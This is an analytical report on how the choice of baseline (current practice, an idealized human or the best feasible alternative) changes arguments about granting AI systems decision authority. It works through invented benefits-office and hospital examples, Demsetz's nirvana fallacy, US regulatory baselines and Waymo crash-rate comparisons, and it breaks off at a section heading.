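# Choosing the counterfactual baseline when arguing for or against AI autonomy

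## What a baseline is and how it can reverse a conclusion

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a baseline is what would happen if an AI system were not given authority to decide. People argue over such authority in driving, medicine, bail hearings, welfare offices and war, and they often disagree about the baseline without noticing. One side compares the AI with the official who decides today, who has a backlog and half the paperwork, while the other compares it with an official who has read everything and is in no hurry. Both sides can accept the same measurements of the AI, make no mistakes in arithmetic, and still reach opposite conclusions.

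### Authority to decide

In this report, AI autonomy means authority for an AI system to make and carry out decisions without a person approving each one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*. They treat a system as fully autonomous when it both makes a decision and carries it out. If the system only analyses and presents information, a person still makes the final decision, at least in theory, though they warn that people may drift into rubber-stamping.

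*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for review, while staff make all the decisions. South Africa's government went further and relied on an automated vetting system to identify who was eligible for a relief grant, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026). The High Court found the system unconstitutional and invalid, and the government has appealed.

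How much authority a system has is separate from how capable it is. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision and grades it by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An office can limit a highly capable system to giving advice, or give a mediocre one the whole job. Greater authority changes the kind of harm a mistake can do. In the framework of *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), flawed advice may degrade a person's decision, but once the system acts, its failures are themselves actions.

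Deciding whether to grant an AI system authority means choosing between two ways of making decisions, and the system's error rate describes only one of them. Suppose a system gets 6% of its decisions wrong. That is worse than people do in some jobs and better than they do in others, so the error rate alone gives no reason to grant or refuse authority. In *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022), Coglianese and Lai argue that the question for public administration is whether human or digital procedures will work better, not whether the digital ones are perfect.

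### Three baselines in one office

In an invented example, an office decides 10,000 benefit claims a year. An AI system that could take over these decisions would get 6% of them wrong, or 600 a year. The office might compare the system with any of three baselines.

The status quo baseline is the people and institutions that make the decisions now, with their actual error rates. In this office, the officials get 10% of claims wrong.

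The idealized-human baseline is a person without some ordinary failing, such as someone who is always attentive, sober, informed and unhurried. An unhurried official with the full file would err in 3% of cases. The office may have seen its best people work that way for a week, but it cannot run like that all year.

The best feasible alternative is the best arrangement, whether human, automated or mixed, that the office could legally put in place with the money, staff and time available. Here it means keeping the officials and adding a second reader for doubtful cases, which brings the error rate down to 5%.

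| Baseline (invented figures) | Error rate | Wrong decisions a year | The AI's 600, by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo: officials in practice | 10% | 1,000 | 400 fewer |
| Idealized human: unhurried, with the full file | 3% | 300 | 300 more |
| Best feasible alternative: officials with a second reader | 5% | 500 | 100 more |

The AI is the same in every row. An advocate can truthfully report that it would prevent 400 errors a year, and an opponent can truthfully report that it would make 300 more than a careful official. The third row weakens both arguments, because the AI improves on what the office does now but the office has a better option than adopting it.

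The choice of baseline changes the conclusion only when the AI's error rate falls between the lowest and highest baseline rates, here 3% and 10%. An AI that erred in 2% of cases would be better than all three baselines, and one that erred in 12% would be worse.

The requirement that an AI be "as good as a human" leaves open which row of the table applies. Reed and colleagues suggest, as a workable standard for regulators, that a system perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. If the situation includes the caseload, the human error rate is 10%. But they also expect human peers to judge the system's performance, and a peer who reviews a single file at leisure will probably have in mind someone closer to the official with a 3% error rate.

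The best feasible alternative, in the third row, can also change. If the office loses its budget for second readers and has no other improvement available, the best feasible alternative becomes present practice, and the same AI goes from making 100 more errors than the baseline to making 400 fewer. If instead a new government doubles the staff and every official can read every file without hurrying, the 3% ideal becomes feasible, and the AI should be compared with that.

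A dispute in New Zealand depends on the choice of baseline. The Public Service Association's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) opposes wider use of automated decisions at the Ministry of Social Development. It also reports that the ministry's overstretched staff wrongly suspended people's payments after job cuts and a hurried change in the law. Those errors are part of the status quo, so on their own they would count in favour of trying something else. The union's remedy is a properly staffed ministry. Whether that is a feasible alternative or an ideal depends on whether a government will pay for it, and the union and ministers disagree about that. The union also argues that automation with less oversight could repeat a mistake on a larger scale, which is a claim about the AI's own record that only measurement can settle.

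The reduction of 400 wrong decisions is a net figure. The AI's 600 wrong decisions might all fall among the 1,000 cases that officials already get wrong, so that it introduces no new errors. If the two sets don't overlap at all, the AI corrects 1,000 decisions but gets 600 others wrong that officials got right. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, distinguish corrections from new errors. They call a good decision that happened only because of the AI a counterfactual hit, and a bad decision that would not have happened without the AI a counterfactual miss. In their illustrative figures for doctors who read scans with an AI's help, errors fall from 2,350 to 2,000 in every 10,000 cases. This net gain of 350 consists of 1,150 hits minus 800 misses, which a comparison of error rates alone would not show.

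### Demsetz and the nirvana approach

Economists had this argument about governments and markets long before anyone had it about AI. In *Information and Efficiency* (1969), Harold Demsetz contrasted two ways of judging an institution. The first, which Demsetz called the nirvana approach, presents the choice as "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement" (quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist). The analyst finds gaps between the ideal and the real arrangement and concludes that the real one is inefficient. In the second, the comparative institution approach, the analyst asks which of several real arrangements would cope best with the problem. Writers now usually use the term "nirvana fallacy" for rejecting a real option because it falls short of an unavailable ideal.

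In the speech *Alligators in Nirvana*, Peirce, a commissioner of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, explains that Demsetz allowed an ideal as a yardstick for measuring how far each practical option falls short. The benefits office shows why this use is harmless. The ideal official makes 300 errors. The second-reader scheme makes 200 more than that, the AI 300 more and present practice 700 more. The options rank the same when measured from zero, because the yardstick subtracts the same 300 errors from each. The ideal distorts the choice only when someone treats it as one of the options.

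Demsetz was criticizing the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued that private firms would invest too little in invention because it is risky, and that government or some other body outside the profit system would have to finance research to get the best result. Demsetz found three fallacies in this style of argument.

The first is that the grass is always greener on the other side. Arrow had found flaws in the market, but those flaws are not evidence of how well a government would do. Peirce repeats an illustration from the economist George Stigler, in which the judge of an opera competition hears the first of two singers, notices some mistakes, and gives the prize to the second without listening. A manager in the benefits office reasons the same way if they learn of the AI's 6% error rate and leave the decisions with the officials without asking how often the officials are wrong.

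Another fallacy is the free lunch, which ignores what an alternative would require. Arrow observed that inventors lacked certain contracts for passing their risks to other people, and called the outcome nonoptimal. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* recounts Demsetz's reply that such contracts cost something to set up and sell, and that if they cost more than they are worth, their absence isn't wasteful. The office commits this fallacy when it holds the AI to the 3% standard without counting the extra staff and hours needed to meet it.

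The last is the belief that people could be different. Insured people tend to take less care (moral hazard), so insurers leave some risks uncovered. Arrow counted these gaps as a defect of the market. Demsetz treated moral hazard as a cost like any other, such as the cost of digging out deep iron ore, and nobody calls it inefficient to leave that ore in the ground. Anyone who calls the gaps a failure is comparing the market with a world in which people take the same care whether or not they are insured. A benefits office makes the same assumption if it expects officials to read the fortieth file of the day as closely as the first.

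The last two fallacies are hard to separate in practice, since tiredness is also a cost and rest can be bought. But they prompt different checks: what the better arrangement would cost, and whether the people in it would behave as the plan requires.

### The same error in both directions

Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, finds all three of Demsetz's fallacies in AI policy. According to Zhang, some commentators list the weaknesses of machines and recommend human oversight without examining the limits of humans, so they compare real AI with ideal humans. Others hold AI to a standard of zero risk, as though the world without AI had none.

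It is just as easy to compare real humans with an ideal AI. Sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented or false statements) because the tools look up documents before answering. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) contrasts this claim with a later evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries. That figure applies only to the products tested, not to newer ones. But a law firm that relied on the advertised rate of zero would have compared its lawyers' real mistakes with the performance of a tool that was not on the market.

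Suppose the imaginary office receives a brochure that gives the AI's error rate as 1%. Compared with the officials' 10%, that would mean 900 fewer errors a year. The AI's true error rate is 6%, which means only 400 fewer, so the brochure overstates the improvement by 500 errors a year. This changes the decision, because the AI would easily beat the second-reader scheme at 1% but loses to it at 6%.

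Peirce has an older example, from Francis Spufford's *Red Plenty*. A Soviet computer scientist is running a program to plan Moscow's potato deliveries and reflects on how slow the street markets are, where old women work out prices with a stub of pencil. The program will do better if the figures are reliable and the lorries can go where it sends them. The program did not work. The scientist was right about the market's faults, but had compared the market with the program as it would run if both conditions held.

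The Institute of Economic Affairs' *Shell Shock* (2018) points out that it is legitimate to compare two utopias, and that the fallacy is failing to compare like with like. Someone planning twenty years of research could reasonably compare an ideal official with an ideal AI, but that comparison won't help the office decide what to do in April.

### Why the advice is hard to follow

Demsetz may have taken the nirvana approach himself. His famous 1967 article on property rights compares land held in common with land in private hands, and concludes in favour of private ownership. Demsetz went carefully through the costs that common owners would face in agreeing on rules, including the problem of a member who holds out for a better deal. But Cole, in *The Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, objects that Demsetz made no effort to estimate the cost of converting the land to private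 property. Cole considers the article a perfect example of the nirvana approach.

Demsetz published the article two years before the advice, so he was not breaking a rule he had already laid down. Cole says that the analysis is too thin to support the conclusion about private property, not that the conclusion is wrong. Fraser Institute writers say that Demsetz did practise what he preached, but this doesn't contradict Cole, because they are discussing the 1969 article, in which Demsetz pointed out that government employees dislike risk too.

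If Cole is right, the person who best described this error had recently committed it, in a paper that set out to compare institutions but did not count the costs of the arrangement it favored. In *The Nirvana Fallacy Revisited*, Posner (2011) describes a similar error by a whole school of economists, who had warned against idealizing government but gradually came to idealize markets. Posner counts the resulting deregulation among the causes of the 2008 financial crisis. Zhang criticizes others for assuming that government will perform well, but makes the same assumption about markets, writing that AI companies under sufficient market pressure will make their systems safer automatically and continuously.

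Another obstacle is that the figure for present practice may not exist. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) argues that a model has to beat what the organization does now, and that many organizations resist writing this down because it is embarrassing. Without that figure, an opponent of the system can define "good enough" to suit their case. To learn that its officials err in 10% of cases, the benefits office would have to pull a sample of old claims and decide them again, and the manager who ordered the audit would then have to report the result.

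## Deciding which comparison the question calls for

Suppose the manager of the benefits office orders the audit and gets all the error rates: 10% for the officials, 6% for the AI, 5% for the officials with second readers and 3% for an unhurried official. Which rate to compare with the AI's depends on the question. The manager would compare the AI with the status quo (10%) to learn whether it would improve on what happens now, with the idealized human (3%) to learn whether it would meet the office's duty to its claimants, and with the best feasible alternative (5%) to learn whether it is the best use of the office's money and time. Here the answers are yes, no and no, and they don't contradict each other because the questions are different.

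### What each baseline is good for

The argument for the status quo baseline is that it shows what would happen if the office refused the AI. If the office changes nothing else, next year's claims will be decided by the officials who err in 10% of cases. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* describes a system that Bauman and colleagues built to reduce pretrial jailing. They compared it with the status quo, the rule that court services already used to set priorities, and the system led to a smaller and more equitable jail population. Court officials could recognize that as progress and act on it. But the comparison can't show whether a simpler new rule would have done as well.

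A worse problem with the status quo baseline is that neglect in the office makes the AI look better. If the office lets its error rate rise from 10% to 15%, the AI's advantage grows by 500 decisions a year, even though the AI hasn't improved.

A claimant who wrongly loses her rent money can say that the office owed her a proper reading of her file. The office can't excuse the error by saying that its officials would have made it too, just as a driver who runs a red light can't plead that plenty of others do. This is why people use an idealized human to set standards, as British law does in holding self-driving cars to the level of "careful and competent" drivers. Nobody would have to improve to meet a standard copied from present practice. But refusing the AI doesn't produce the ideal official. If an office rejects an AI with a 6% error rate because an ideal official would have a 3% rate,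 it keeps its current officials and their 10% rate. And if no office could reach 3% with any staff it could hire, it is hard to see how claimants could have a right to that rate.

An advantage of using the best feasible alternative as the baseline is that an AI that beats it also beats the status quo, since carrying on as before is always a feasible option. The reverse doesn't hold. This is also the only baseline that accounts for what else the money could do. US presidents have required agencies to reason this way since 1993. The executive order, quoted by Dudley (2025) in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, directs agencies to weigh the available alternatives, including not regulating, and choose the one with the greatest net benefits unless a statute requires otherwise.

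The weak point is the word "feasible", because an opponent of the AI can always describe another scheme. If nobody will fund the second readers, they are no reason to refuse the AI. So the manager should ask what the office will do if it turns the AI down.

The office should compare the AI with the best feasible alternative when deciding whether to grant it authority, because the office can only choose among things it can do. It should use the idealized human as the baseline when setting standards and hearing complaints. An auditor checking a year later whether the change helped needs to compare the results with the earlier status quo.

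### The world without the measure

American regulators have had to write down a baseline for more than forty years. Federal agencies estimate the costs and benefits of their major rules using a method that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets out in Circular A-4. The current version dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023 but returned to it in February 2025, after the White House (2025) told OMB's director to do so in an executive order of 31 January.

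The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2017) defines a baseline as the best assessment of the world without the proposed rule. *Baselines*, from the free-market Mercatus Center, explains that this differs from the world before the rule. After an accident at one factory, for example, other companies inspect their own plants, and a new safety rule deserves no credit for accidents those inspections would have prevented anyway. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should allow for changes in the market and other outside conditions, for upcoming rules, and for how far people obey existing rules. They should also account for likely improvements in technology, since ignoring them overstates both the costs and the benefits of a rule.

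Suppose the benefits office is already training new officials who will bring the error rate down from 10% to 7% next year. The AI, at 6%, would then prevent 100 errors next year instead of 400. The comparison should also account for changes in the AI's error rate, which may fall if the system improves or rise as the claims change.

Agencies often choose baselines badly. The Mercatus Center scored the baselines of 72 rules from 2008 to 2010, and they averaged 2.4 out of 5. In four rules the baseline was missing or unclear, and in fifteen the agency asserted one without evidence. When the Department of Labor proposed a limit on coal dust in 2010, it assumed that the number of citations for breaking the rule would stay the same as in the previous year. The EPA made a bigger error in 1997, when it estimated what the Clean Air Act had achieved since 1970. It ignored other reasons why air might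 have improved, and in its scenario without the Act, six American metropolitan areas had worse air than Bombay. It put the benefits at between $6 trillion and $50 trillion. The Mercatus Center is sure that the true figure was much lower, but offers no estimate of its own.

Even a sound projection can mix several causes. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, asks analysts to separate the effects of an agency's decision from those of laws Congress has already passed, and from changes firms make early because they expect the rule. If officials start keeping tidier files because they have heard that an AI is coming, an evaluator should report that improvement separately, since it results from the plan to adopt the AI rather than from the AI's decisions.

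The EPA's economists use "baseline" for the world without any action, but in environmental reviews it usually means the conditions that exist now, and reviewers consider "no action" separately as one of the alternatives. Aviation Airport Development Law's *The California Supreme Court Clarifies Environmental Review Baselines* (2010) warns that developers often confuse the two. It also describes a dispute over new licences for existing projects in a river basin. Conservation groups wanted to compare the projects with the river as it would have been without them, but the court used the river as it stood when the new licences came up.

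### One rule, three baselines

In 2011 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the Department of Transportation's trucking agency, wanted to require electronic recorders that log how long drivers spend at the wheel, because drivers were falsifying their paper logs. But the agency was also rewriting the limits on those hours, and nobody knew which version would be adopted. In *Electronic On-Board Recorders and Hours-of-Service Supporting Documents* (2011), FMCSA therefore calculated the value of three versions of the recorder requirement under each of three sets of hours rules that might be in force.

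| Hours rules assumed as the baseline | Recorders for drivers who keep paper logs | Those drivers, plus most buses and bulk hazardous loads | All drivers under the hours rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules | 715 | 654 | 334 |
| Proposed rules, 10 hours' driving a day | 799 | 738 | 418 |
| Proposed rules, 11 hours' driving a day | 859 | 798 | 478 |

The figures are net benefits in millions of 2008 dollars a year, at a 7% discount rate. The narrowest requirement has the highest net benefit in every row, which the Mercatus Center praises as useful for the agency to know. Moving from the current rules to the 10-hour proposal adds exactly $84 million in every column, and moving to the 11-hour proposal adds $144 million. The proposed hours rules would affect only long-haul drivers with paper logs, and all three requirements cover those drivers, so the choice of baseline could change the recorders'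 value but not the ranking. Agreement across baselines is reassuring only if they differ in a way that could have changed the result.

The agency was more careful about behaviour. It started from estimates of how often drivers broke the hours rules and adjusted them for a recent fall in violations and crashes. It put the recorders' effectiveness at only 40%. It also cited an online survey in which 77% of respondents admitted deliberately breaking the rules. People chose whether to respond, so the figure can't be generalized to all drivers, but it makes a baseline of perfect obedience hard to defend.

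Under that baseline, every driver already obeys the hours rules. By the agency's own figures, the narrowest requirement would then lose its $734 million of safety benefits, and carriers would avoid the $398 million cost of complying better with those rules. The only remaining benefit would be saved paperwork, even though the recorders are meant to catch drivers who break the rules. Subtracting $1,586 million for the recorders from $1,965 million in saved paperwork leaves $379 million a year, about half of the agency's estimate.

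### Worse off than what?

The choice between the status quo and the idealized human reflects a philosophical disagreement about harm. On a comparative account, an act harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. On a moralized account, it harms them if it leaves them worse off than they had a right to be. The choice of account usually makes no difference, since most people would have had what they had a right to, but it matters when present practice already gives people less than that.

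The law on pollution damage relies largely on comparison. The Joint Assessment Team's *Baseline* (2003), a set of slides for American officials who assess such damage, defines the baseline as the condition a resource would be in today if the spill or release had never happened. The baseline can differ from the resource's condition just before the spill, since other, permitted events might have changed it in the meantime. The polluter has to make up the difference between the baseline and the resource's actual condition, even if the resource was already in poor condition before the spill.

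At an invented hospital, 1,000 night-time scans a year show a dangerous bleed. The hospital has promised patients that a qualified radiologist will read its night-time scans, and it can afford one. Instead it leaves the scans to exhausted junior doctors, who miss 200 of the bleeds. A radiologist would miss 50, and an AI system reading the scans alone would miss 120.

The AI prevents 80 missed bleeds a year compared with what happens now, but leaves 70 more than if the hospital had kept its promise. Suppose the AI misses a patient's bleed that the juniors would also have missed but a radiologist would have caught. Putting the AI in charge harmed this patient on the moralized account, but not on the comparative one. The verdicts are reversed for a patient whose bleed the AI misses and a competent radiologist would have missed too, but a junior would have caught by luck. That patient is worse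 off because of the AI, but still got as good a reading as the hospital had promised.

On the comparative account, the hospital can tell the first patient, "You lost nothing, because our juniors would have missed it too." It can say this only because it broke its promise. The account also implies that the worse the hospital's night service is, the fewer patients it harms by handing the scans to a mediocre machine.

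But under a moralized account, we can't tell who was harmed until we know what people have a right to. In this case, they have a right to what was promised. In most disputes about AI, the parties disagree about what people have a right to, so calling the outcome a harm only restates the disagreement. The account is also a poor reason to refuse the AI if the hospital will otherwise leave the juniors in charge, because refusing it would lead to 80 missed bleeds a year.

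The hospital's decision not to hire a radiologist is separate from its later decision about whether to use the AI. The first patient has a complaint about the hiring decision whether or not the AI is running. To decide whether to use the AI, the hospital should count the bleeds that each available option would miss. The hospital can be right to switch the AI on and still owe the first patient compensation.

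The count itself depends on a projection of what would happen without the AI. Suppose an inspector would force the hospital to hire a radiologist after one more year, but would drop the matter if the AI were in place. Over five years the AI would miss 600 bleeds. If present practice continued, the juniors would miss 1,000, which is 400 more than the AI. But if the inspector forced the hire, the hospital would miss 200 bleeds in the first year and 50 in each of the next four, for a total of 400, which is 200 fewer than the AI. If the order is only a possibility, the AI has the lower expected total as long as the order's probability is below two-thirds. Running the AI for a year while recruiting the radiologist would be better than either, with 320 missed bleeds. Whether the hospital could do this depends on whether the inspector keeps pressing it to hire.

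### Four common faults

The easiest mistake to make is changing the baseline partway through an argument. Lehner and Yeo describe a September 2023 report that compared Cruise's driverless taxis with human-driven taxis in San Francisco and found that the driverless ones had 94% fewer at-fault accidents. About a week later, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person about 20 feet as it pulled over. People called it a freak accident because a human driver would not have done that. This may well be true, but it compares the car with a driver in one situation, while the report compared whole fleets. The accident should be counted as one that the AI caused and a person would have avoided, but it can't replace the overall count. The usual sign of this mistake is evidence about averages followed by a conclusion about what "a human"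 would never do.

Writers who idealize only one side often reveal it in their verbs. Officials "can" consult a colleague and "would" notice a forged letter, while the AI "did" miss 6% of cases. Dudley similarly complains that in the 2023 version of Circular A-4, OMB specified that competitive markets be "well-functioning" but didn't require the same of government action. Idealizing one side is harmless if the writer says so and treats the result as a limit on how well that side could do. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, estimates what would happen if an algorithm alone decided which reports to pursue. Where staff chose to pursue a report that the algorithm would have dropped, the paper assumes that dropping it would have left the child no worse off. That assumption guarantees that the algorithm beats the staff, and the paper presents the result as a best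 case. Quoting it as a finding about real performance would idealize the algorithm.

A subtler fault is to build one human out of several. For example, three officials might each decide the same 300 claims, 100 each about illness, housing and income. Each official specializes in a different group, and gets 2 claims wrong there and 10 wrong in each of the other two, for a total of 22 errors, or about 7%. For nearly every mistake the AI makes, a critic will be able to find some official who would have caught it. But a critic who credits all these catches to "a human" is comparing the AI with a composite official who makes only 6 errors, or 2%, which none of the three can match. This fault shows in lists where "a human" knows the medical rules, remembers the housing rules and can read a payslip, with no mention that these are different people. The office could make the composite a feasible alternative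 by sending each claim to the right specialist, if the caseload allowed it.

Hindsight makes the composite more convincing. Lehner and Yeo describe a malpractice suit over a cancer that a radiologist missed. The defence argued that nobody could have read the scan correctly without knowing where the cancer was, and that experts who thought they would have seen it were fooling themselves. The plaintiff won more than $800,000. Because of the same hindsight, Lehner and Yeo expect experts to overestimate how often an AI leads people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

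Some texts never state a baseline. They use words like "unsafe", "unreliable" and "not ready", or "safer" without a "than". A reader can test such a sentence by adding each baseline in turn. In the benefits office, "The AI is not accurate enough to replace officials who err in 10% of cases" is false if accuracy is all that matters, but "The AI is not accurate enough to meet the standard of an unhurried official" is true. If the writer would accept only one of these versions, its baseline is the one the writer should have to defend.

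### Who has to prove it

When the evidence is thin, the result often depends on who has to produce it. The usual rule is that whoever wants a change must make the case, which puts the burden on the AI's supporters. This has some sense behind it. The supplier and the office hold most of the data, and the claimants didn't ask for the experiment. But the rule also means that nobody ever has to justify the officials' 10%, and a doubtful case stays with them by default. (One check on this habit, the reversal test, asks whether people would also oppose a change in the opposite direction.)

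US regulatory guidance sometimes points the other way. In its 2003 circular, OMB placed "a particularly demanding burden of proof" on agencies that want certain economic controls, such as price controls in competitive markets or limits on who may enter an occupation. It exempted entry controls that are indispensable to health and safety, such as tests for pilots. The 2023 revision dropped the burden-of-proof phrase, and the White House's order restored it. Dudley defends the stricter wording, arguing that such controls have often hurt the public and helped organized interests.

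OMB wasn't writing about AI, but a law that reserved a job for humans would look much like a limit on entry. On this reasoning, a regulator who wants to stop a private firm from using AI for routine bookkeeping should have to show why, while a company that wants to put an AI in charge of an aircraft should have to show that it is safe. A government office that hands its claims to an AI should also have to justify the change, because it uses public power and its claimants can't go elsewhere.

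Assigning the whole burden of proof to one side is still too crude, because the parties make different claims. The AI's supporters should show its error rate and a measured error rate for present practice. An opponent who says second readers would do better should show that the office could and would pay for them. Someone who appeals to a duty should say where it comes from and whether anyone can meet it.

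Both sides also have to allow for uneven evidence, because an AI's failures can be easier to see than its successes. Lehner and Yeo give an invented example in which doctors read scans with an AI's help. Of every 10,000 patients, 250 have a cancer found only because of the AI, and 100 have one missed because of it. Lehner and Yeo assume that 80% of the misses come to light, because a missed cancer usually leads to a review, but only 1% of the extra finds, because hardly anyone reviews a correct diagnosis. The hospital would then know of 80 patients the AI had harmed and two or three it had helped. Once the blame for the known failures is included, the hospital is about 16% worse off than without the AI, even though the value of the medical outcomes more than doubles. If the burden of proof had to be met from the hospital's case files, the result would almost always go against the AI.

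How much proof to demand should depend on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the benefits office doesn't know whether its AI errs in 6% of cases or 14%. If it refuses a good system, it loses 400 correct decisions before it can reconsider next year. If it adopts a bad one and can reverse that after a year, it also loses 400, so it should adopt the AI if the lower error rate is more likely. But if the contract runs for three years, adopting a bad system loses 1,200 correct decisions, and the office should want to be at least 75% sure the system is good. It could negotiate a break clause, or have the AI decide a few months of claims in parallel, with only the officials' decisions taking effect, and then audit a sample of both.

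## Measuring what people do now: driverless cars and human drivers

Human error is easier to measure on the road than in a benefits office, because police have recorded crashes for decades and highway agencies estimate how many miles people drive. Most of the evidence on driverless cars concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

Waymo describes the comparison as using counts of crashes and miles driven, for both its own cars and human drivers. But the raw human counts don't measure the same thing as Waymo's, so analysts have to adjust them first. Leaving out two of the usual adjustments would shrink Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82% to about 53%.

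### Building the human crash rate

An analyst first chooses which crashes to count, and this choice changes the measured crash rate even when the driving is the same. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study in which human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco had one crash every 15,414 miles, or 65 per million miles. When the researchers counted only impacts at 5 mph or more, which they took to carry a meaningful risk of injury, the rate was one every 85,027 miles, or 12 per million.

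The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, makes operators of driverless cars report their crashes. Until June 2025 they had to report any damage at all. The records for human drivers come from the police, and people don't call the police about a scuffed bumper. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions between vehicles or with objects, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. An analyst who counted everything in both sets of records would be comparing Waymo's minor collisions with more serious crashes by human drivers. Injuries and airbag deployments are better outcomes to compare, since police records are more likely to include them.

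Tow-aways are a less objective measure than they look, because operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even if a person could have driven it home with the same damage. In the federal reports, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car needed a tow and 159 in which the other vehicle did.

The human drivers also have to be driving in similar places. Waymo takes state crash records for the counties where it operates, keeps only passenger vehicles, and leaves out freeways, where it has driven few miles so far. It then weights the human crash rate in each part of a city by the share of its own miles driven there. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues explain why a county average is not enough. One driverless fleet in San Francisco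 began testing in areas where people crashed less than the county average. After its commercial launch it moved into denser areas, and the human rate for its mix of streets rose to more than 30% above the average. Using the county average would have overstated the fleet's safety relative to human drivers during testing and understated it after launch.

People also don't report all their crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. A driverless car records its own collisions, and its owner has to report them. Waymo therefore adjusts the human injury rate upward. If police record 68 of every 100 injury crashes, dividing their count by 0.68 gives the full number, which is 47% higher. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries.

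Crash rates for driverless cars and human drivers should both count crashed vehicles per mile. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's records give the per-driver figure, because the company counts every crash involving one of its cars and divides by those cars' miles. The human figure must therefore count crashed vehicles too. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, or about 1.8 per crash. If an analyst divides the number of human crashes by human miles, a fleet that drives exactly like people will appear to crash about 1.8 times as often as they do. Scanlon and colleagues cite several published comparisons with this error, which is easy to make because official summary tables list crashes rather than vehicles.

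Finally, the analyst has to say how much chance could have changed the result. People drive billions of miles in a large city, so their crash rate is precise. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the driverless fleet's rate and depends on how many crashes the fleet has had. Analysts usually model such counts with a Poisson distribution, in which the typical random variation is about the square root of the count. A fleet that had 100 crashes could easily have had 90 or 110, while one that had two could easily have had none or four.

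### The RAVE checklist

Researchers from Waymo, its then competitor Cruise, insurers and universities met in Washington in January 2024 to agree on how to do such studies. The meeting led to the Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation (RAVE) checklist. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) makes fifteen recommendations on study quality, transparency and the interpretation of results. It divides them into specific items, most of which are marked as required or recommended. Researchers must deal with differences in crash reporting, use matching units, give the dates and sources of their data, and say whether a person was supervising the cars.

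The study's question must also be specific. Under the checklist, "Is a particular ADS safer than human drivers?" (an ADS is an automated driving system) is unacceptable because it doesn't specify which crashes and drivers the study will compare. An acceptable question is whether one system, with nobody at the wheel, has a lower rate of police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same area.

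Under the checklist, analysts who can't remove a bias should test how much it matters or choose the method that understates the AI's safety. The reader then knows that the system is at least as good as the published figure. This is sensible protection against overselling, but the most likely figure may be higher than the published one.

The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile rather than miles between crashes. A car that goes 1 million miles between crashes, where people go 750,000, beats people by 250,000 miles. So does a car that goes 500,000 miles where people go 250,000. But the first car has 25% fewer crashes per mile than people, and the second has 50% fewer.

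The checklist leaves some choices to the analyst. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) ranks studies that account for mileage above raw incident reports, but warns that the validity of those studies depends on how the analyst constructs the human benchmark. The checklist requires analysts to address reporting differences but only recommends that they address differences in where and when people drive. The two main studies of Waymo disagree most about how to handle differences in where people drive.

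### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's latest data release, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), covers 271.3 million miles driven with no human driver through June 2026. The miles were driven in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

| Outcome, per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
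| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

These figures include crashes that were entirely someone else's fault. Over the whole distance, average human drivers would have had about 1,024 crashes with an injury, and Waymo had about 183. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere from roughly 79% to 85%.

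The 95% reduction is based on far fewer events, about 3 serious crashes compared with an expected 58. A count of 3 is compatible with a true average between about 0.6 and 8.8, so the reduction could be anything from 85% to 99%. The count could also rise, because Waymo uses police reports to classify serious injuries and lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the report. A fourth serious crash would lower the reduction to 93%.

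The reduction is much larger for intersection crashes than for front-to-rear crashes. At intersections, Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have been in 404. They were in 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, where human drivers would have been in 169. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a better driver can do less to prevent them if the car behind fails to stop.

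The results have been steady as the mileage has grown. In an earlier release, at about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes with serious injuries, 83% fewer with airbag deployments and 82% fewer with any injury. A still earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covered 56.7 million miles. It found 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, and no significant increase in any of eleven types of crash. Waymo publishes the data behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, but they have to rely on Waymo for the mileage.

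### The insurers' study

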